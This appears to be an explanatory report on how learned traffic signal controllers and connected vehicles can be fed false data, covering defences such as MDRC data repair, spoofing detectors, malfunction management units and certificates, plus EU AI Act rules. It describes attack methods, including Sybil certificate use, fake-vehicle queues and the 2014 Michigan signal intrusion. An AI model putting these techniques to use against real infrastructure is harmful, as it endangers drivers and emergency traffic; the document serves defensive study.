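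Training the policy itself to be safe does not give equivalent protection. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked policies trained to limit danger as well as complete their task. In one test, six cars met at an intersection without signals, and the attacker altered one car's observations. The attacker looked for an action by that car that would stay dangerous even after the others tried to compensate, then made small changes to its observations to produce that action. This attack caused a higher penalty for near-collisions than simpler attacks did. But it requires access to the policies' internal parameters, and Zhu and colleagues do not report crashes.

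A separate safety layer can also fail if it relies on what other cars report. Xu and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every vehicle cooperates and shares accurate data without delay. Their system requires a gap of only ten centimetres between cars, so a false position that is off by a metre could make a dangerous manoeuvre pass the check. *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (2023) combines learned coordination with a safety controller that allows for noisy observations but not for deliberately false ones.

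Accurate data would not fully protect the cars from a hostile driver either. On the roundabout, Xu and colleagues' cars were more likely than not to enter ahead of a circulating car if it was more than 1.39 seconds away, while human drivers waited for gaps of 3.89 seconds. The smaller gaps helped cut the median travel time by 14%, but in one case the circulating car had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. A hostile driver could refuse to slow down. To be safe against that, the entering car would have to wait for a larger gap and lose some of the time saved.

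## Repairing corrupted sensor data before the controller acts

After false data is detected, a signal controller still lacks the true number of waiting cars. It can fall back on a timetable or act on an estimate of the true traffic. *MDRC*, released in September 2026, describes a neural network that produces such an estimate from corrupted data and passes it to an unchanged controller. In simulation, average travel time was 6.77% lower under attack and 12.75% lower after sensor failures than with *RobustLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier repair method. The improvement over no repair was much larger.

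### Removing noise step by step

MDRC uses a diffusion model, a kind of neural network best known for generating images. Its developers started with records of accurate traffic data, added random noise, and trained the network to estimate the noise:

noisy value = a × true value + b × noise

Here a and b are known numbers with a² + b² = 1. Suppose a queue has 5 vehicles, a is 0.8, b is 0.6 and the noise is 1.5. The noisy value is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 4.9. If the network estimates the noise correctly, it can recover the queue:

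(4.9 − 0.6 × 1.5) / 0.8 = 5

If it estimates the noise as 1, the answer is about 5.4.

The network can make these estimates because traffic follows patterns. It receives an intersection's readings together, along with the previous signal phase and several earlier traffic states. If four cars were waiting a few seconds ago and their light is still red, a reading of one car is probably wrong.

When the signal is running, MDRC treats the corrupted observation as one of these noisy examples. It estimates the noise, removes part of it, and repeats both steps until little noise should remain. Earlier diffusion models worked through every noise level in turn, but MDRC skips most of them to save time.

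When a sensor fails, its reading is missing rather than noisy. MDRC then keeps the readings from the working sensors and estimates the missing ones, revising its estimates at each step to fit the known readings.

### Training across cities

RobustLight needs a separate model for each city, whereas MDRC starts from one shared model trained with a method called Reptile. In each round, a separate copy of the model trains briefly on each city's data, and the shared model then moves a tenth of the way towards the average of the copies. For example, if one of the network's weights is 2.0 and training moves it to 3.0 for Jinan and 2.4 for Hangzhou, the average change is 0.7 and the new shared weight is 2.07. After many rounds, the shared model needs only a little extra training to suit any of these cities.

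A new city can use the shared model as it is or first tune it on local data. Tuning made a large difference in MDRC's tests of models moved between the two Chinese cities. With CoLight, a learned controller that also uses data from neighbouring intersections, the untuned model made traffic slower than leaving the data unrepaired in 10 of 25 tests. After tuning on 100 local samples, the model did so in only one. A city would therefore need at least a small amount of local data that it could trust.

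Sensor data may be harder to repair in larger networks. On a simulated network of 192 intersections in New York, the untuned model did worse than RobustLight when a quarter of the sensor data was missing. The developers suggest that CoLight spread the errors, because each intersection it controls uses data from others. *DiffLight* (2024), which proposes a diffusion-based controller for missing data, describes a similar problem across 48 intersections. Errors in filling gaps and choosing phases accumulated, and most of the other methods it tested quickly got worse.

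### The attacks and the results

The MDRC experiments corrupted the observation in four ways:

- Random noise changes every number unpredictably.
- An action-changing attack looks for the false observation that shifts the policy's choice of phase the most.
- A value-lowering attack looks for the false observation that makes the controller's own estimate of future reward as low as possible.
- Sensor loss removes the data from one or two of an intersection's four sides.

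The second and third attacks can change each number only within a fixed limit. The attacker does not have the controller's internal parameters but can query it and receive its choices or value estimates. Someone at the roadside could observe the choices but not the value estimates. A low estimate also does not guarantee a bad choice, because crowded roads lead to low estimates whichever phase is green. The third attack may therefore work partly by making every road look crowded.

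The developers ran the tests in CityFlow, another traffic simulator. The table shows averages of their published travel times, in seconds. The first two rows cover CoLight and MPLight, another learned controller, on three traffic datasets. The last two cover MPLight and a version of MaxPressure, a rule that is not learned, on five datasets.

| Corruption | Fixed timetable | No repair | RobustLight | MDRC |
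|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 406 | 438 | 352 | 324 |
| Attacks aimed at the policy | 406 | 441 | 321 | 308 |
| A quarter of sensors lost | 416 | 425 | 323 | 328 |
| Half of sensors lost | 416 | 1,004 | 664 | 534 |

Compared with no repair, MDRC cut travel time by about 28% under attack and 40% after sensor failures. RobustLight already achieved most of that reduction. MDRC's advantage over RobustLight was about 8% under random noise but only 4% under attacks aimed at the policy. When sensors failed, MDRC's whole advantage came from the tests with half the sensors missing.

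Even with MDRC, when half the sensors failed, the average trip took longer than under a timetable, which needs no sensors. MDRC beat the timetable in five of those ten tests, and RobustLight beat it in none. A city with that many failed sensors might do better to switch to the timetable until it fixes them.

Repair can also make a controller perform worse. Under the strongest uniform random noise, MDRC made MaxPressure 1% to 4% slower in four of the five sets of traffic data. MaxPressure already performed well under this noise. In one Jinan test, its average travel time without repair was 321 seconds, compared with 497 for CoLight without repair and 330 for CoLight with MDRC. When half the sensors were lost, MaxPressure was slower than CoLight, at 1,060 seconds compared with 699.

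A smaller test on a network in Cologne shows how close repaired traffic came to normal, which these comparisons do not. Random noise raised the average trip time of ordinary vehicles under MPLight from 54.4 to about 67.5 seconds. After tuning on 50 local samples, MDRC lowered this to 62.2 seconds for one kind of noise and 64.9 for another, removing about 40% and 20% of the added time. With MaxPressure, it removed about half.

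### Real measurements and real equipment

MDRC's developers also ran two tests outside a traffic simulator. The first used an hour of morning-peak measurements from a real intersection, where twelve detector channels each gave one reading a second. They disabled six channels and had MDRC estimate the missing readings from the six remaining channels, the four previous traffic states and the previous signal phase. The estimates were much closer to the true readings than the data with half the channels missing, and tuning on local data improved them further.

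That is an easy standard to beat, and each detector's usual reading at that time of day would have been a harder one. The test also measured only the accuracy of the data. It could not measure the effect on delay, because recorded traffic cannot respond to a different signal.

The second test ran for 9.16 hours at an intersection with four roadside radars and a commercial signal controller. A program called FuzzyLight recommended a phase every second, and MDRC could repair its input. The system had a decision available in 99.79% of 32,389 cycles and missed about 70. It never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. A roadside computer checked every recommendation, and the commercial controller still enforced the timing limits.

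Processing took about 38 milliseconds per one-second cycle, the sum of separate measurements of 28 milliseconds for MDRC on a similar server and 10 milliseconds for the rest of the system. Speed is one of MDRC's main advantages over RobustLight. In simulation, MDRC took 0.03 to 0.16 seconds, while RobustLight took 0.13 to 1.5 seconds.

The long run showed that the equipment could work together quickly and reliably, but the developers did not report whether traffic moved faster. To avoid disrupting traffic, they tested attacks and sensor failures only in simulations and on recorded data.

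### Another system has to raise the alarm

MDRC repairs corrupted data but relies on another system to detect the corruption first. In the simulated attacks, the developers skipped detection and applied MDRC to the attacked data, as if a detector had caught every attack.

The tests covered missed alarms only for lost sensors. With half the channels missing in one set of Jinan traffic, the average trip took 704 seconds without repair, 485 seconds when the detector found 60% of the missing channels, and 386 when it found 80%. In Hangzhou, with a locally tuned model, the times were 667, 585 and 536 seconds. With the signals on a timetable, trips averaged 428 seconds in Jinan and 496 in Hangzhou, so repair gave shorter trips than the timetable only in Jinan, and only when the detector found 80% of the missing channels.

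The detector in this test never raised a false alarm, but a real one would. MDRC might then treat an unusually long real queue as an error and reduce its reported length, leaving drivers with too little green time.

A sensor that stops reporting is also much easier to notice than one that reports plausible false data. Suppose the attacker in Cologne gradually adds fake vehicles until the north road appears to have ten more than it does. If no alarm goes off, MDRC never runs and the controller acts on the false report. A late alarm may not help much either, because MDRC moves data towards normal traffic, and a queue of ten looks normal at rush hour. The earlier states it uses for context would also be false, and consistent with the latest report.

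MDRC would have a better chance of repairing the data if the detector identified the north road as the source of the corruption. MDRC could then discard that road's data and estimate the queue from the other roads' data, as it does when a sensor fails.

Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, designed a detector that looks for individual false vehicles. It compares their reports with roadside cameras, which cover about 91 metres. Vehicles can send reports from more than 300 metres away, so beyond the cameras' range the detector estimates where each car should be from the one ahead:

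expected spacing = speed × reaction time + stopping distance

The expected spacing is 22 metres at 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a stopping distance of 7 metres. The detector ranks vehicles by how far their reports differ from the estimates. It then recalculates the signal plan, leaving out each of the five most suspicious vehicles in turn. If leaving one out reduces the predicted delay by more than a set threshold, the detector flags that vehicle.

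Shen and colleagues tested the detector on the two attacks that Chen and colleagues had used against I-SIG. When every vehicle was connected, it caught every attack without a false alarm. When only 25% to 75% were connected, it caught at least 95% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 7%, or roughly four to nine false alarms an hour at the rate of signal decisions in these simulations. With the false alarm rate reduced to 1%, it caught only 70% to 79% of attacks.

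A detector like this may make repair unnecessary when an attacker only adds fake vehicles, because the controller can ignore them. Repair is more useful when a sensor fails or an attacker hides real vehicles, since the controller then needs an estimate of what is missing.

### Training the controller to tolerate bad data

A designer can also train the controller itself to cope with unreliable inputs, without relying on an alarm. In 2019, Rodrigues and Azevedo proposed several ways to do this in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the neural network during training so that it does not depend too heavily on any one input. They also gave the controller the time since each phase was last green, which remains available even when every sensor fails.

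One controller receives, for each phase, only the longest queue among the lanes that phase serves. This limits the effect of a failed sensor. If two lanes have queues of 6 and 8 and the second sensor fails and reports zero, the controller still receives a 6. But the design doesn't protect against fake vehicles that exaggerate a queue. If an attacker reports a queue of 20 in either lane, the controller receives 20, and the accurate reading from the other lane has no effect.

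Training on traffic incidents does not always make a controller better at handling them, even without an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues trained three kinds of learned controller on five road networks, with and without blocked lanes. When they tested the controllers with blocked lanes, those trained in normal traffic often did better. They suggest that the others had adapted too closely to the particular incidents used in training. Rodrigues and Azevedo had earlier found a benefit from such training, but only at a single intersection, where the effects of an incident cannot spread through a network.

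Letting a controller keep learning while in use was also unreliable. On a grid of 16 intersections, Nguyen and colleagues took a controller trained in normal traffic and let it keep learning in traffic with incidents. Average travel time jumped from about 150 to nearly 400 seconds. Performance gradually recovered but remained erratic.

These results suggest that a controller trained on one kind of disruption may handle another badly, which an attacker could exploit. They do not measure resistance to attack, because the disruptions were blocked lanes rather than false data.

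### Attackers who know about the defence

An *adaptive attacker* knows how a defence works and designs the attack to get past it. MDRC's developers call their action-changing and value-lowering attacks adaptive, but these adapt to the controller, not to MDRC. The attacker chooses false data that would mislead the controller if they arrived unchanged, but MDRC changes them first. A harder test would let the attacker search for data that still mislead the controller after the repair.

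Diffusion models can remove malicious changes from an image before another network classifies it, and standard attacks often fail against this defence. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), its randomness and repeated steps make it hard for attackers to calculate which changes will fool the classifier. An attack may therefore fail only because this calculation was wrong. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack designed for these defences that succeeded where standard ones had failed.

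*ADBM* (2024) found that even later adaptive tests of one such defence had been too weak. Under a more thorough attack, a classifier using a version of the defence classified 46% of images correctly, compared with 90% without an attack. These figures do not apply to traffic, but the calculation needed for such an attack might be easier there, because MDRC works with only 20 or 32 numbers per observation, far fewer than the pixels in even a small picture.

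The detectors' testing has a similar gap, because Shen and colleagues used attacks that were not designed to avoid detection. An attacker could try to avoid detection by keeping each false position close to the one the detector predicts. That would probably also limit the damage, because the false cars that added a lot of delay were usually more than 18 metres from their predicted positions.

In *A data-driven method for falsified vehicle trajectory identification by anomaly detection*, Huang, Feng and Liu (2021) compared each vehicle's speed and spacing with those of other vehicles and caught more than 97% of false trajectories. Their method assumes that most vehicles report real data and that false trajectories differ from normal driving. The first assumption could fail if an attacker used enough Sybil vehicles, and the second would fail if the attacker copied normal driving. The researchers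 warn that false data can obey the laws of vehicle motion, pass ordinary plausibility checks and still disrupt a signal.

Haydari and colleagues also tested their alarm only on attacks that were not designed to evade it. Al Mallah and colleagues used minimax weights, which are meant for an attacker who responds to the defence, but they simulated a simpler attacker. Shi and colleagues went further and trained new fault injectors against their self-diagnosing vehicles. These vehicles still crashed less often than ordinary vehicles.

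Saleh and colleagues recommend testing both plausibility checks and more robust training against attackers who react to them. The MDRC experiments did not include even a much simpler attack, one that always adds the same number of vehicles to the same road. The most damaging realizable attack in Cologne was of this kind. Random noise, by contrast, raises some readings and lowers others, so the errors can partly cancel out.

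## What stands between these attacks and real roads

Most of these attacks require a signal that runs a reinforcement-learned policy, and many also require it to trust data from passing vehicles. There is little public evidence of such signals on real roads. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) reported that nobody had ever deployed a reinforcement-learned signal controller, and listed uncertain vehicle detection among the obstacles. Beijing has since introduced several signal systems described as AI, but that term can refer to very different technologies.

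### "AI" signals in Beijing

Nineteen intersections in Beijing's Haidian district use cameras and a large AI model, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). The model analyses traffic flow and queue lengths, and can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. When an intersection is congested, the system lengthens the green by 1 to 15 seconds. At 13 of the intersections, average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%.

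False messages from a car would probably not affect this system, because it gets its data from roadside equipment. If 15 seconds is a firm limit, it also restricts the effect of any false data. Suppose a road normally gets 40 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle, or 44%. Another 15 seconds would raise its share to 55 of 105 seconds, or 52%. By comparison, ten fake vehicles per lane in Cologne raised the attacker's share from 46% to 66%.

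The navigation company Amap launched a different system in November 2026, described in Beijing Daily's *“车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (2026). It covers nearly 100 intersections. The system estimates traffic from people using Amap's app, so it needs no new cameras, and it sends timing recommendations to the traffic police. Vehicles spent 19.4% less time stopped on average.

Amap's system is closer to the ones that attackers deceived in Cologne and Monaco, because members of the public control the devices that supply its data. Someone who could make many phones appear to be waiting on one road might get that road more green time. How easy that would be depends on how Amap filters its data and how closely the police review each recommendation, and the article describes neither.

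Some of the improvement came from changes that engineers could make without AI. At one intersection, redistributing the existing green time cut stopped time by 23.3%. At another, giving traffic from one direction its own phase cut stopped time by 28.9%. People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明* (2026) describes a Beijing pilot in which drivers no longer wait at a red light while the crossing road is empty. Actuated signals can also achieve this.

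None of these articles mentions reinforcement learning, but that doesn't rule it out. *Traffic-R1*, by Zou, Yang and colleagues, describes a language model trained to control signals, partly by reinforcement in a simulator, and small enough to run on the kind of chip found in phones. A city could install a model like this and describe it only as AI. To judge which attacks might apply, an outsider would need to know how the developers trained the system, what data it receives and whether it controls the lights or only advises someone who does.

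North American results that carry a city's name can also be mistaken for road tests. The US Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) reports that deep reinforcement learning cut total time spent by up to 19% compared with the city's own signal plan, but only on a simulated Sheppard Avenue. Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, reduced delay by 4.9% to 19.9% compared with actuated control, also in a simulation, which was based on traffic data from Coral Gables, Florida.

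Before moving from simulation to the street, one recent learned controller would need to be calibrated with local detector and incident data, comply with signal-safety rules, and be tested under real disturbances with human oversight, according to AlphaGalileo's research announcement *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption*. MDRC's nine-hour run with a commercial controller tested part of this.

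### Limits that the policy cannot override

At a real intersection, other equipment stands between the policy and the lights. *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) describes the most important piece, the *malfunction management unit*. Wires on its circuit board connect the phases that may be green together. If the controller signals any other combination, or a yellow or red light that is too short, the unit overrides it and makes the lights flash, usually red.

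The unit works the same way whether the controller's mistake comes from a software fault, a misled policy or an attacker who has taken over the controller. The permitted signal combinations are in the wiring, so nobody can change them over the network. Someone who opened the roadside cabinet could remove the unit and show green in every direction, but would risk being seen.

Other limits control how long each light lasts. A minimum green gives waiting drivers time to start moving, and clearance time lets vehicles leave the intersection before the next green. A 5-metre car that enters a 20-metre-wide intersection at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) just as the yellow ends needs (20 + 5) / 13.9 = 1.8 seconds to clear it. If the conflicting road got its green immediately, the car could still be in the way.

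| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction management unit | Conflicting greens, very short yellows and reds | Red in every direction, short or badly timed greens |
| Minimum green and clearance times | Greens too short to use, traffic released before the intersection is clear | A busy road that gets only the minimum every time |
| Maximum green | One road holding the green indefinitely | Queues that grow over many cycles |
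| Fallback timetable | Decisions based on false data | Delay from a poor timetable, or an attack that raises no alarm |
| Human operator | A long and obvious failure | A short attack, or one that looks like ordinary congestion |

Some of these safeguards fail if an attacker gets into the controller. Ghena and colleagues found that they could use the network to change the minimum and maximum times for each light, so an intruder could rewrite the limits that would otherwise restrain a policy misled by fake vehicles. An intruder could also change a fallback timetable stored in the same controller.

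An intruder can also cause delay by requesting conflicting greens, which makes the malfunction management unit switch the lights to flashing until a technician visits the intersection. Ghena and colleagues point out that an attacker could disable signals faster than technicians could reset them. The unit still protects drivers, who face a flashing light instead of oncoming traffic that also has a green.

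Switching to a timetable is not always worthwhile either. In Cologne, it would have helped only against the attacker who could change every reading, though a better timetable might have helped more often.

### Why the same protection is harder to build for a car

A circuit board can hold a signal's safety rules because those rules do not depend on traffic. Two crossing roads conflict at any hour, but whether a car can safely accelerate depends on what is in front of it. The car in *Stop-and-Go* crashed after its policy made it accelerate with a gap of about two metres. The same acceleration would normally be harmless with a gap of 50 metres, so a safeguard has to measure the gap rather than simply forbid the acceleration.

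An emergency brake with its own sensors can keep an attack from causing a collision with a vehicle directly ahead. It is less useful when the danger is out of sight, such as a car approaching from behind a building, because it may then have to rely on messages that an attacker can falsify.

There is also much less time to correct a mistake with a vehicle than with a signal. In the spillback example, the queue took almost ten minutes to fill the road, so an operator watching a camera might notice and switch to another plan. In *Stop-and-Go*, the crash came one second after the trigger.

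Delay can also endanger people. Ghena and colleagues describe an attacker who turns lights red to slow emergency vehicles during another attack. None of the safeguards in the table would reliably prevent this, because a red light is always a permitted state. Simulations that report only average waiting time don't show this harm, since one ambulance hardly changes the average.

### What a valid certificate proves

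A connected vehicle signs each message with a secret key. It also sends a certificate in which a trusted authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to an approved device. The receiver uses that public key to check the signature. If the check succeeds, the message came from a device that holds the secret key, and nobody altered it on the way.

Signing messages with certificates stops an outsider with a radio from inventing messages and anyone from changing an honest car's report in transit. Certificates can also limit what a device may ask for. For example, an ordinary car's certificate would not allow it to request a green light as an ambulance.

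A car signs whatever position its software provides. If the car is 100 metres from the stop line and its software reports 20 metres, the signature is still valid, because the message has not changed since the car signed it. The attacker does not have to steal the signing key. Controlling the software that writes the messages, or the position data it receives, may be enough.

Privacy makes the problem harder. If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with enough receivers could follow it around a city. Connected vehicles therefore change certificates regularly and may have several valid ones at once. If a car had twenty and its software used them all at the same moment, a roadside receiver that only checked signatures would count twenty vehicles. Secure hardware can prevent this by allowing only one certificate at a time, unless the attacker can bypass it.

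*Misbehaviour detection* deals with false messages that carry valid signatures. Each receiver checks whether the messages it gets are plausible. It can ignore a suspicious message immediately and send the evidence to a central authority. The authority combines evidence from many receivers and can revoke the sending car's certificates, so that receivers stop trusting its messages.

Revocation has to be cautious, because almost all drivers are honest. Imagine a city with 500,000 connected cars, 50 of which send false reports on a given day. A detector catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags one honest car in a thousand:

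attackers flagged: 50 × 0.95 ≈ 48

honest cars flagged: 499,950 × 0.001 ≈ 500

Fewer than one in ten of the flagged cars is an attacker. If the authority revoked certificates after a single alarm, it would mostly punish drivers with faulty sensors. Waiting for more evidence avoids this but gives an attacker more time, so a signal also needs its own checks on incoming reports.

### A break-in at working signals

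Attackers may not need to deceive a policy if they can get into the equipment around it. In 2014, Ghena and colleagues tested a network of just under 100 signals in Michigan with the road agency's permission. Its wireless links were unencrypted, its devices used default passwords, and its controllers had a known software flaw. An attacker at one point in the network could send commands to any intersection.

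The team showed they could change the lights on command at a real intersection. An attacker with the same access could freeze the lights, change their timing or give one driver a series of green lights.

An attack that worsens signal timing could be the hardest of these to notice. Ghena and colleagues expected it to look like poor traffic management, whereas red lights in every direction would quickly attract attention. They cite a Boston study which estimated that retiming 60 intersections in one district could save $1.2 million a year. An attacker who made the timings worse could impose similar costs.

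Some of the problems had simple solutions. Ghena and colleagues recommended encrypting the wireless links, blocking unnecessary network traffic, updating the software and replacing the default passwords. The manufacturer had already fixed the software flaw in an update, but the update notes didn't mention the flaw, and the agency's controllers still ran an older version. Some passwords couldn't be changed without new software from the manufacturers.

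Sensors had weaknesses too. A researcher at the security company IOActive (2014) reported flaws in traffic equipment that could make lights stay green or red too long. Ghena and colleagues write that he took full control of a wireless detector buried in the road. Some of these detectors were hard to repair because updating them would require digging them up.

These findings are twelve years old, so they do not show how well cities protect their signals now. They do show that data from a city's own detectors can be false, even if no vehicle sends reports. An intruder in a poorly protected network might also be able to alter every reading, as in the simulated Cologne attack that Saleh and colleagues classed as unrealizable.

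No known attack on a working signal has exploited a learned policy. In the Michigan tests, researchers took direct control of the lights, and the Colorado commuter who turned lights green used a device meant for emergency vehicles. But few learned policies are known to be in use, so the lack of incidents is little evidence of how well they would withstand an attack.

### When European rules apply

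The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including safety components used to manage road traffic. For example, under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but one that analyses traffic without directly changing how it is managed is not. A service like Amap's, which advises the police, might therefore avoid these duties in Europe, even though it is vulnerable to false data in the same way.

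Two other parts of the draft could exclude some signals. Its rules apply only if a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity, a status for organisations that provide essential services. Whoever classifies the system should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, and a malfunction management unit might count as one. The draft separately excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity, so it would probably exclude a detector that only looks for attacks.

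*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, then clarified that a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, a system meant only to improve performance or efficiency does not have a safety purpose.

That makes the position of a learned signal less clear. A policy trained only to shorten waits seems meant for efficiency, so its status may depend on whether its failure would endanger anyone. The protection against conflicting greens suggests it would not. But the Commission's draft warns that a failure in a signal system that communicates with road users could cause gridlock, block ambulances and make accidents more likely. The draft predates the new definition, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

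The July regulation also postponed the duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Many city signals installed before December 2027 therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

Whether retraining counts as a significant change could also matter, because retraining can alter how vulnerable a policy is. If it doesn't count, a city might deploy a more vulnerable policy before 2030 without having to meet the Act's requirements on robustness and third-party attacks.

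US guidance on signal security has focused on the network. FHWA's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) alerted transport departments to the Michigan findings and encouraged them to strengthen the connections between control centres and roadside equipment. Stronger connections would make it harder to take over a signal or alter its data from inside the network, but would not stop a car with a valid certificate from reporting a false position.
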